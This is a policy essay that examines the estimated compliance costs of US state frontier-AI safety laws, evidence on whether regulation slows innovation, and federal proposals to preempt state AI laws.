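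He then added up ten years of costs, discounting later years by 2% a year. With every business covered, he put the risk-assessment rule at $8 billion to $12 billion, which is about ten times too high. The first year costs $354 million and each of the next nine costs at most 30% of that, or $106 million, so the ten-year total is at most $1.3 billion before discounting. With discounting, his inputs give $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. His totals for the automated-decision rule in the same scenario, $31 billion to $49 billion, are too high by about the same factor. The error affects both the official and chatbot totals, so it does not change how they compare, but the dollar figures are too inaccurate to cite.

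Even the corrected totals are very little help in estimating the cost of frontier AI laws. California's $354 million is large because 52,326 businesses would each spend $6,768. Five frontier developers spending the same amount each would pay about $34,000 in total. To reach $354 million, each of the five would have to spend about $71 million, more than 50 times the highest staff cost calculated above for RAISE.

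The figure of $6,768 per business does not show what a safety framework under SB 53 would cost either, because planning for biological weapons and escaped models is a different job from reviewing how a shop handles customer data. A supporter of the bill who cited it for that purpose would be making the critics' mistake in reverse. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, such as one used in hiring. That estimate does not cover the separate rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added after the Commission's proposal.

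### A bill that could cost trillions

Rinehart's third study, *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), concerns AB 1018, which would regulate automated decisions in employment, housing, health care and many other fields. He asked four chatbots to estimate the hours and wages compliance would require, and projected the costs over ten years. Most estimates fell between $2 million and $6 million per business. He then had the chatbots list the affected industries and matched their answers to California's business statistics. Even if only 5% of those businesses had to comply, he wrote, the total could reach the low trillions.

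Rinehart warned that these totals are "sure to be higher than actual impact", and at least one of the figures behind them looks wrong. Claude's highest estimate of a developer's first-year cost was $132,000, and its estimates of yearly costs nearly doubled once audits began in 2030. A developer that paid twice the first-year cost in all ten years would spend $2.6 million, but Rinehart reports $8.3 million.

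AB 1018 could still have been very expensive. University of California Health, a single public health system, estimated that its own compliance would cost $42 million at the start and $24 million a year afterwards. The bill regulated the uses of AI, as many free-market critics prefer. A new law of that kind applies to hospitals, banks and landlords, far more organizations than the handful of laboratories covered by a law on frontier models. Matt Perault of a16z avoids this problem by relying mainly on existing laws, but a critic who wants new rules for each industry should expect them to cost more in total than SB 53.

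### Whether chatbots can show that official estimates are too low

In March 2025 Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources", which suggested to him that officials systematically underestimate costs. In September he described the same results differently, writing that the chatbots were usually close to the official first-year figures but predicted much higher costs in later years.

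His first-year numbers don't fit either summary well. For the privacy risk assessments, the official estimate was 120 hours. ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included that figure, while Claude's and Grok's estimates were higher, at 400 to 580. For the automated-decision rule, the official estimate was 240 to 360 hours. ChatGPT's range of 80 to 300 hours was mostly below that, and Claude's and Grok's estimates were above it, at 450 to 730.

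The September summary is right about later years. The state's economists estimated that updating a risk assessment would take 18 to 36 hours a year, and the chatbots' estimates were all higher, ranging from 40 to 240 hours. The official figure looks low because 18 hours is only a little over two working days to review the assessment, revise it and file the yearly certification. The chatbots' estimates add little to that reason for doubt.

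These chatbots have never filled in the forms, and nobody gave them records of how long the work took. They generate plausible numbers from their training text, which may include the official estimates and trade groups' complaints. Claude and Grok may agree because they were trained on similar documents. Their arithmetic is also unreliable. In the AB 1018 study, Grok listed a mix of staff that averages $79.50 an hour, then used rates of $70 and $65.

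Rinehart took encouragement from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. The researchers gave the models interviews with those people and measured how well the simulated answers matched the real ones. Rinehart told the chatbots to act as compliance officers, but he did not give them interviews with any, and he had no data on actual hours to compare with their answers.

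None of Rinehart's three articles tests the chatbots' estimates against companies' records, though such a test would not be hard to design. A researcher could take 20 older rules that the chatbots had not already read about and for which companies have recorded their hours, ask the chatbots to estimate the hours from each rule's text, and compare the answers with the records. If the chatbots came closer than the agencies had, their estimates for AI laws would deserve attention. Rinehart does call the March estimates "heroic" and describes the chatbots as a gut check, and they are reliable enough for little more than that.

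### Whether disagreement between chatbots shows an unpredictable law

Rinehart also argued that the RAISE Act itself could prove unpredictable, because sophisticated AI models produced different estimates of its compliance cost.

His other results count against this. The highest first-year estimate for RAISE is 2.6 times the lowest, compared with 6.4 times for California's privacy risk assessments and about four times for the Commerce Department's fairly simple reporting rule. By this measure, RAISE was the most predictable of the three in its first year. Its ratio rises to 5.7 in later years, but that depends on the 1,600-hour figure, which may be an addition error.

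Chatbots' estimates can differ for reasons unrelated to the law. Rinehart found that in the answers from all three chatbots in his March study, cost depended heavily on a company's size and existing legal staff. Unless the question specifies the company, one estimate may be for a 50-person startup and another for Google. In the AB 1018 study, each chatbot also set its own wage assumption, from $65 an hour for Grok to $250 for Gemini. The widest gap in that study, 13.4 to one, is between Claude's highest figure for a business that builds an automated system and Gemini's lowest figure for a business that uses one. Those businesses have different duties, so their costs would differ even if the chatbots gave identical estimates for each type of business.

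A control would help here as well. If the same chatbots' answers differed just as much about a familiar law, such as the rules for filing a yearly tax return, their differences over RAISE would not be evidence about RAISE. The wording of RAISE would be better evidence that the law is unpredictable. For example, it gives a new state office the power to consider further reporting requirements.

### Past forecasts and actual spending

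Rinehart has better evidence for his general distrust of official estimates. He cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office examined 200 estimates of paperwork burdens and found that 76 gave hours but no dollar figure. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Officials often relied on the personal judgement of program staff, and internal reviews missed significant mistakes.

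The review is a good reason to treat the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours as a guess. It does not support the claim that such guesses are usually too low, because of the two mistaken estimates Rinehart quotes, one was too high and the other too low.

None of the developer-cost figures above measures what a company spent to comply with a frontier AI law. Rinehart published all three studies before any state law on frontier models took effect, and California's appropriations committee calculated only what SB 53 would cost the state. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so large developers should by now have most of a year's legal bills and staff time to count. A useful account would separate the safety testing they already did from the work the law added, and record any releases the paperwork delayed. The companies, including those that say the laws are too expensive, are best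 placed to produce one.

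## Whether safety laws reduce innovation or favour large firms

Free-market critics worry most that safety laws would discourage investors from funding companies and engineers from publishing models. Nobody records these losses, so economists look for them by checking whether places or products under a new rule fell behind similar ones without it. Critics of frontier AI bills make at least five predictions that economists could test this way.

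| Prediction | What to look for | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Less investment | Fewer funding deals for regulated developers than for similar companies elsewhere | Interest rates, or a change in investors' enthusiasm for AI |
| Companies leave | Developers move research staff, not only a registered office, after a law passes | Taxes and housing costs |
| Fewer open-weight models | American developers stop publishing models above 10^26 FLOP but keep publishing smaller ones | Commercial secrecy |
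| Slower launches | Models arrive later where the law applies | Privacy law, or a shortage of chips |
| More concentrated markets | Large developers gain sales faster than in markets without the law, or companies stay just below a size threshold | The cost of training |

State laws on frontier AI are too new for studies of whether they reduce innovation or favour large firms, so the best evidence comes from privacy law and the regulation of medical devices and nuclear power.

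### Investment after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people control over how companies use their personal data, and a company that breaks it can be fined 4% of its worldwide revenue. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. They assumed deals in both places would have followed the same trend without the law, and attributed the gap that opened afterwards to the GDPR.

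*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, which published the study, reports that monthly deals by EU companies fell 26.1% relative to those by American companies. The drop was 34% for early-stage deals and about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

The finding is more convincing because the companies most exposed to the law lost the most. But the study covers less than a year of enforcement, and the effect was largest in the first six months. The comparison with America may also overstate Europe's loss. If each region had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to America, Europe would have lost 10% of its deals but would appear 18% behind America.

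A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors became less likely to lead a group of investors in a European company, or to invest in one alone. Lead investors usually do most of the work of judging a company, so unfamiliar rules may have put them off.

Critics can fairly cite this research as evidence that a technology law can reduce investment quickly, but it is a poor guide to the size of any effect from SB 53. The GDPR applies to businesses of every size and restricts data that many of them depend on, whereas SB 53 covers a handful of developers and does not restrict their business model. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $400 million under the GDPR and $1 million per violation under SB 53.

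Jia and her co-authors suggest that investors held back partly because nobody knew how strictly each country would enforce the GDPR. A state that keeps changing its AI reporting rules could create the same doubt.

### The apps that disappeared from Google's store

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) give a larger but less reliable estimate in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. Using a model of the app market, they calculated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

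Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. It had begun removing apps that were outdated or broke its privacy rules, on a larger scale than ever before. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters and had been shrinking at a similar rate beforehand.

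The reply seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps, but it weakens the finding that fewer new apps appeared less. The Oxford researchers suggest that new apps fell because Google had become better at rejecting copies and junk. But Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which stricter screening of junk would not obviously cause. Janßen and colleagues had no group of unaffected apps for comparison, however, and they acknowledge that one is hard to find because the GDPR protects Europeans wherever the developer is based.

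Their survey of 650 German app developers produced more modest results, which are easier to believe. One in seven developers said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The state AI laws are unlikely to cause this kind of loss. An app that earns $500 a year doesn't justify paying for an hour of a lawyer's time, so even a small legal duty can lead its developer to withdraw it. But a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations won't abandon the model because it has to write a report about it.

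### When fear of lawsuits reduces innovation

Critics have one very good example from research on liability, but several other results point the other way. In the 1980s DuPont supplied polymers, a type of plastic, to companies that made medical implants. One customer, Vitek, made faulty jaw implants and went bankrupt in 1990, so its patients sued DuPont, which still had money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Many suppliers then stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

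Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose reputation had suffered directly. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who could buy polymers elsewhere. This suggests that losing polymer supplies was a major cause. DuPont's own polymer patenting did not fall noticeably. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting began to recover four or five years later.

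A law that covers only the largest AI developers could do the same kind of harm. Suppose a developer sells $2 million of model access a year to a biotechnology start-up and thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the start-up's product will cause $100 billion of harm. If the developer had to pay for all of it, its expected liability would be $10 million a year, so it would do better to refuse the customer. The start-up would lose its supplier even though the start-up is exempt from the law. Galasso and Luo say this might happen in artificial intelligence, because harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are small companies that would go bankrupt if sued.

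This is a more serious problem for Gabriel Weil's proposals than for the enacted state laws. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 would make even a careful developer pay for some harms, while SB 53 gives victims no new right to compensation. Weil could answer that an AI developer can make its own model safer, whereas DuPont could not redesign Vitek's implants. The developer might then keep supplying the biotechnology start-up, depending on how much of the risk it can remove.

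Lawsuits against a product's makers seem to do less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major set of lawsuits (seven years on average), it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the researchers found no slowdown in patenting or in other product categories. Devices that companies introduced during or after the lawsuits were also safer.

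Seven years is a long time in AI, so even a temporary slowdown could matter more there than it does for hip replacements.

Moderate liability may even increase research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined large American manufacturers in the 1980s and estimated that the average level of liability cost raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Companies apparently spent more on making products safer. At very high levels of liability, the effect turned negative. The study compared companies at one time, so part of the relationship could run the other way, with inventive companies paying more for insurance because their products are new and risky.

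An earlier study by Galasso and Luo supports the same conclusion with a better research design. When some states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, patenting of medical devices fell there relative to other states. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may have less reason to buy safer equipment.

This evidence doesn't justify a general claim that liability discourages or encourages innovation. Liability for an AI catastrophe is probably closer to Viscusi and Moore's "very high" costs than to the average manufacturer's, which supports the critics. But the manufacturers they studied faced accidents that insurers understood and covered, so we can infer almost nothing from the 15% figure about a developer facing a trillion-dollar claim.

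### What happened when regulators stopped requiring the strictest approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices generally need only registration, while Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence. In a survey of mostly young companies, that approval cost $75 million on average. The usual process for Class II devices cost an average of $24 million and delayed products by an average of ten months.

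*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that stayed in their class or moved later. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%. Small companies with little regulatory experience increased their innovation the most, and the number of companies entering the device market for the first time rose by 600%.

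These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler's slides on an earlier draft, *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, give the increases as 15 patents a year from a base of eight, and 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5. He describes the results on accidents after these moves as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". Rogers found no significant increase in serious accidents, but the data are noisy enough that a real increase could have gone undetected.

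Even so, this is good evidence for the critics' case against licensing. The strict approval process reduced innovation, most of all among newcomers, as the critics predict licensing would. The same objection would have applied to the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, which had no exemption for small companies.

Rogers studied soft contact lenses and other established products, though, and the FDA relaxed its rules for them after years of evidence about their risks. He regards advance review as a "compelling approach" for high-risk, groundbreaking inventions, and warns that relaxing it while people are still discovering how a device can fail may increase the danger. People are still discovering how new frontier models can fail, too. A licensing agency could follow his findings by relaxing its rules for older kinds of model once their failures were well understood, but the 2024 draft did not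 require its agency to do so.

Rogers's results for the lowest-risk devices are a problem for critics who oppose both licensing and liability. When the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, their makers could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with federal rules. Serious accidents then fell, mainly for devices made by large companies, which could not escape lawsuits through bankruptcy. He concludes that the threat of being sued partly replaced approval in keeping devices safe.

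Weil also cites nuclear power as an argument against licensing. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) studied 107 American plants and found that average construction costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. For one standard design, indirect expenses such as engineering services and supervision accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. New safety rules caused some of this increase by forcing builders to redesign plants during construction. MIT's summary of the research, *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* (Chandler, 2020), describes changing safety rules as only one of numerous factors.

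The researchers measured what plants cost to build, but not how many plants the licensing system prevented. Their work does suggest that changing the rules mid-project is expensive. A training run takes months rather than a decade, so an AI regulator would have fewer chances to change the rules during any one project.

### Investment in California since SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and investors have not avoided the companies it regulates. According to the L.A. Times' *Billionaire tax or not, California still dominates venture funding* (2026), companies in California had raised $366 billion in venture capital by late August. Anthropic and OpenAI, both subject to SB 53's heavier duties, raised half of that. The National Law Review's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026) says the total was nearly twice the state's previous record for a whole year.

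California's share of the national total is less clear. The L.A. Times puts it at around 90%, but also says that California raised three times as much as all the other states combined, which would be a 75% share. An earlier L.A. Times article, *Billionaire exodus?* (2026), reported that California raised more than $335 billion in the first half of the year, when the national total was just over $400 billion, so its share for that period was probably in the low eighties. Before the AI boom, it was usually roughly half. Much of the increase comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the three-to-one comparison is correct, the other states raised about $122 billion, and California's share without those two companies would be 60%.

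The figures cannot show that SB 53 did no harm, because nobody knows how much California would have raised without it. If the law had reduced investment by 5%, from $385 billion to $366 billion, the missing $19 billion would be less than a third of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter alone. An ordinary change in the timing or size of one funding round could hide that effect.

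Investment in AI was also growing almost everywhere. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on figures from the research firm CB Insights, says that worldwide AI investment in the first nine months of 2026 was 2.8 times as high as a year earlier. European start-ups had their best quarter since mid-2022, although the EU's AI Act covers more models than SB 53 does. It would be a mistake to credit the AI Act with that result or SB 53 with California's record.

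The investment boom makes it hard to believe that SB 53 has had a very large effect. If the law had cut investment by as much as the GDPR apparently cut European deals, California would have raised almost $500 billion by August without it. That isn't impossible, but a critic would need evidence for it.

Deal counts for smaller companies would be more useful, since two giant fundraisers cannot distort them. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) reports about 4,700 American deals from seed (the first round) to Series E (the fifth major round) in the first three quarters of 2026. The number has grown every year since 2024, and seed deals reached their highest level in about three years. These national figures cover all industries, so they show only that start-ups in general were not short of first investors. A proper test would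 compare AI developers approaching SB 53's thresholds with other AI companies of the same age.

### Companies leaving the state

Critics warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive developers out of California. The departures the L.A. Times described in 2026 involved billionaires worried about a proposed wealth tax, not AI companies avoiding SB 53. According to the newspaper, California's engineers, investors and existing companies make it difficult for anyone in AI to set up elsewhere.

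A company may also have several reasons for moving. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, and blamed a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. The next month he endorsed SB 1047. Anyone counting departures after an AI law would need to check the stated reason and whether the engineers moved too.

The threat of relocation has also weakened now that several states have similar laws. From January 2027, a developer that moves to Texas will still have to obey New York's law unless it stops offering frontier models in New York.

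### Delayed launches and open-weight models

Companies have delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Apple brought Apple Intelligence to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following spring, and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold its Llama models that could interpret images from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

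The critics are right that regulation sometimes leads companies to delay or withhold products. But these disputes were about privacy and competition, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. A company that may have to retrain a model without Europeans' data, or open its phones to competitors, has a good reason to wait. Publishing a safety framework and a report on each model is much less work than either.

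New York's law will allow a better test. If developers start releasing models in other states weeks before New York and say the filing requirements are the reason, the critics will have direct evidence. If developers release them everywhere on the same day, the law might still have delayed the launch nationwide, so researchers would also have to compare the time between training and release before and after 2027.

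The prediction about open-weight models is harder to test, because few are large enough for the state laws to cover. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model from a major American developer in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the laws' threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were smaller still. SB 53 could therefore affect open releases mainly by discouraging developers from publishing their best models, which most already kept private for commercial reasons.

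In July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. If Meta publishes fewer large models after 2026, critics who blame SB 53 will need to show that the company would not have cut back without the law.

Liability makes the critics' prediction more plausible, because a law that made developers pay for harm caused by strangers misusing their models would give them a strong reason not to publish the weights. SB 1047 might have discouraged developers from publishing the weights of the largest models.

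### Whether the laws favour the largest developers

Regulation often costs a small company almost as much as a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's revenue. The GDPR research fits this pattern. Jia and her co-authors found a 30.3% relative drop in deals for companies up to three years old. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology that websites use for advertising and analytics. They found that sites dropped smaller suppliers when the GDPR took effect. Concentration in that market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share, but the increase in concentration had faded by the end of 2018.

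California and Illinois reverse the usual pattern by reserving their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The direct effect should be a slight advantage for smaller developers, so critics who say these laws favour OpenAI need to explain how exempting its smaller rivals from those duties would help it.

A size threshold can discourage companies from growing past it. Suppose that growing from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would subject a developer to heavier duties costing $1.35 million a year, the highest staff cost calculated above for the RAISE Act. That is about 7% of the extra $20 million, so the developer would probably still grow. Only a company very close to the $500 million threshold would have reason to stop growing. Economists could check for this by counting how many developers report revenue just under the threshold.

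Start-ups that build products on a regulated model could also pay more if the developer raises its prices. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, staff costs of $1.35 million and a $1 million audit would add up to 0.47% of revenue. If the developer passed on the whole amount, a start-up that spends $1 million a year on model access would pay an extra $4,700. A larger developer could spread the same cost over more customers.

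Concentration rose after the GDPR because customers chose well-known suppliers, apparently thinking they were safer. The same could happen in AI if a hospital or bank preferred a developer with an audited safety framework to a small one without it. But the hospital would have less reason to worry than a website owner did in 2018, because it is not responsible for the developer's compliance with SB 53. A small developer could also publish a framework voluntarily, though it would then have to pay for work that the law exempts it from.

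AI funding is already highly concentrated, for reasons that have little to do with safety laws. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 27 companies received about a third of the world's venture capital in the third quarter. Kommersant reports that the number of AI deals worldwide fell by 21.4% in the first nine months of the year, while the money invested nearly tripled. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps out far more competitors than $1.35 million in compliance costs could.

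The greatest risk to small companies is probably losing access to the best models, as implant makers lost access to polymers. Developers already restrict access for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model. If legislators add strict liability, researchers should watch whether developers start refusing customers in fields such as biology and medicine, and whether those customers can find another supplier.

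## Whether differing state laws justify a federal override

A frontier developer that can easily afford to comply with one state's safety law could still have good reason to worry about complying with fifty. If every state required its own safety framework, auditor and type of incident report, the developer would repeat much of the work in each one. It might also face two laws that it could not obey at the same time. Industry groups and many free-market writers therefore want Congress to override state AI safety laws.

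Keith reported that Matt Schruers of the CCIA made this case at a Washington panel on December 1, 2026. Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it, and said that smaller businesses might leave states where compliance became too difficult. This is a real difficulty for websites, but those laws have nothing to do with frontier models. None of the three state frontier laws forbids something that another requires.

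The Cato Institute worries that one state's laws can affect people in other states. Technology companies often find it easier to follow one state's rules everywhere, so legislators in California can end up writing rules for people in Texas. This is a fair complaint about who makes the rules but a weaker one about cost, because a company that follows the same rules everywhere pays to comply with only one set.

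Defenders of the state laws usually reply that states are acting because Congress has not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. This is a good defence of the state laws today, but it doesn't settle how much power states should keep once Congress passes its own law.

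In September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment thought that overriding all state AI laws was probably unnecessary. But it thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, because that is a national industry and the federal government is building expertise in it.

### How many state laws apply to frontier developers

People who want an override often cite the number of state AI bills. The CCIA counted 1,134 introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

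Very few of them concerned frontier models. When the CCIA published its count in November 2025, governors had signed only one of the three frontier laws, California's SB 53. CSIS compared six state frontier bills: these three, the vetoed SB 1047, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed. Utah considered another in 2026. Frontier developers must also obey some more general AI laws, such as a Texas law against building systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Even so, using the figure of 1,134 to describe the burden of frontier safety laws greatly exaggerates it.

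The CCIA also estimates that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group's chief economist expects to come from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on the CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws of every kind. SB 53 puts no duties on a hospital or bank that uses a model, so it is hard to see how repealing it would make them adopt AI much faster.

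### What one document can satisfy

CSIS found that American and foreign rules are converging on four duties: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the transparency provisions of the three state laws substantially identical. CSIS also found that the rules differ on which models and harms they cover, but the widest gap is between the European Union and the American states.

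A developer can therefore write one framework for all three states. It can also use one incident-reporting procedure, since a report that meets the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois also meets California's 15-day deadline. It must still send its reports to separate state offices and register in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires an outside audit, which no document written for California will satisfy.

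Audits could become the most expensive source of duplication. If ten states each required a separate audit at $1 million, the hypothetical fee used earlier for New York, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on audits. If the states accepted one another's audits, the developer would need only one and would spend 0.2%. The states could agree to this themselves, or Congress could require it while still letting them regulate.

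Utah's bill shows how a new state might copy most of the existing rules and add its own. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia's HB 286 used the existing thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and California's 15-day deadline. It also required a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that children were likely to access. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

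### From the moratorium to executive orders

| Attempt | State laws it would override | What it would put in place | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | All laws written specifically for AI, for ten years | Essentially nothing | The Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly | A federal task force to sue states | No court ruling yet |
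| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors | Its authors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | A stronger version of the same duties | Summary published, but no full text |

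The moratorium was part of the large budget package that Republicans passed in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) correctly warned that it would block frontier bills such as RAISE, along with much other AI regulation, without a federal framework to replace them. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the package. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so the margin overstates how united senators were against preemption.

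Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were seeking support for another version by November. Three weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

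Butler responded that a president cannot eliminate state laws. He is right, because an executive order cannot override a state law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it, so the task force has to persuade a court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, which proposed a policy statement in July 2026 saying that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC told the commission that it had no such power.

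Federal pressure may change state laws even without a court ruling. Utah's bill died after the White House letter. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law. But Colorado's leaders were already considering revisions in September 2025, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

### Why a supporter of federal rules opposed the June draft

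As a concession to the states' defenders, the Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pay for audits by government-licensed organizations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would run the system with $100 million a year.

Bullock considers this the best federal framework anyone has proposed. He thinks Illinois lacks the staff and legal powers to run a complicated audit system, and that auditors chosen and paid by developers will compete to be lenient. Federal officials could set conditions for an auditor's licence. They could also set a minimum standard for safety frameworks, which California cannot do. He complains that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms.

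Bullock nevertheless concluded that the draft, as written, would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. For three years, the clause would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Some commentators thought this phrase covered only the three frontier laws. Bullock would have accepted overriding those three in exchange for the rest of the draft, but he expects judges to read the phrase more broadly.

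He bases this prediction on cases such as *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. A California law set rules for how slaughterhouses treated pigs and other animals that could not walk, and banned the sale of meat from those animals. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode even the sales ban for pigs at federally inspected slaughterhouses, because the ban in effect regulated how they operated. A judge might treat a state law on children's chatbots the same way. The law might apply only to companies that operate chatbots, but if they could obey it only by having the model retrained, it would in effect regulate development. Bullock is more confident that the draft would override the Texas law and Colorado's replacement act.

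He worries even more about future laws. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and he expects them to pass stricter ones between 2027 and 2029 in response to more capable models. Over 200 state lawmakers made a similar objection in a joint letter.

Whether the draft was worse than nothing therefore depends partly on what those future laws would have done. A critic who expects them to be bad would count the three-year ban as a benefit. Bullock also fears that Congress might leave a framework from 2026 in place indefinitely, but this draft's override would have expired unless Congress renewed it. His objection to the unclear wording is stronger, since it applies whether the future laws are good or bad.

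Cato had nearly the opposite worry about the three years. Most of the federal system would expire too, so companies might build their procedures around rules that soon disappeared. Cato was otherwise fairly favourable. It liked the flexibility of letting developers write their own frameworks, and it thought private auditors might stop officials from using invented safety concerns against a company they disliked. But it warned that industry could capture the licensing of auditors.

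On June 12, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the order was so complicated to follow. Cato, a libertarian think tank, and Bullock, a lawyer who works on catastrophic risk, both cited this episode and agreed that a published procedure would be better than improvised orders. The case for a federal law therefore does not depend on state laws differing.

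### What the FRONTIER Act would override

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. Trahan (2026) defends the clause by arguing that the scope of the override matches what the act itself would do. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the change in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

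The clause does not mention liability, so Rhode Island could apparently still pass Gabriel Weil's strict liability bill. This should bother free-market critics, many of whom fear lawsuits more than paperwork. The act would override state liability law only for licensed auditors. Nobody could sue an auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

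The word "new" makes it unclear whether the override would displace the three existing state laws. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, which suggests that it would. But if "new" means obligations created after the act passes, those laws would survive, and developers would have to obey both them and the federal act, even though the override was meant to simplify the rules.

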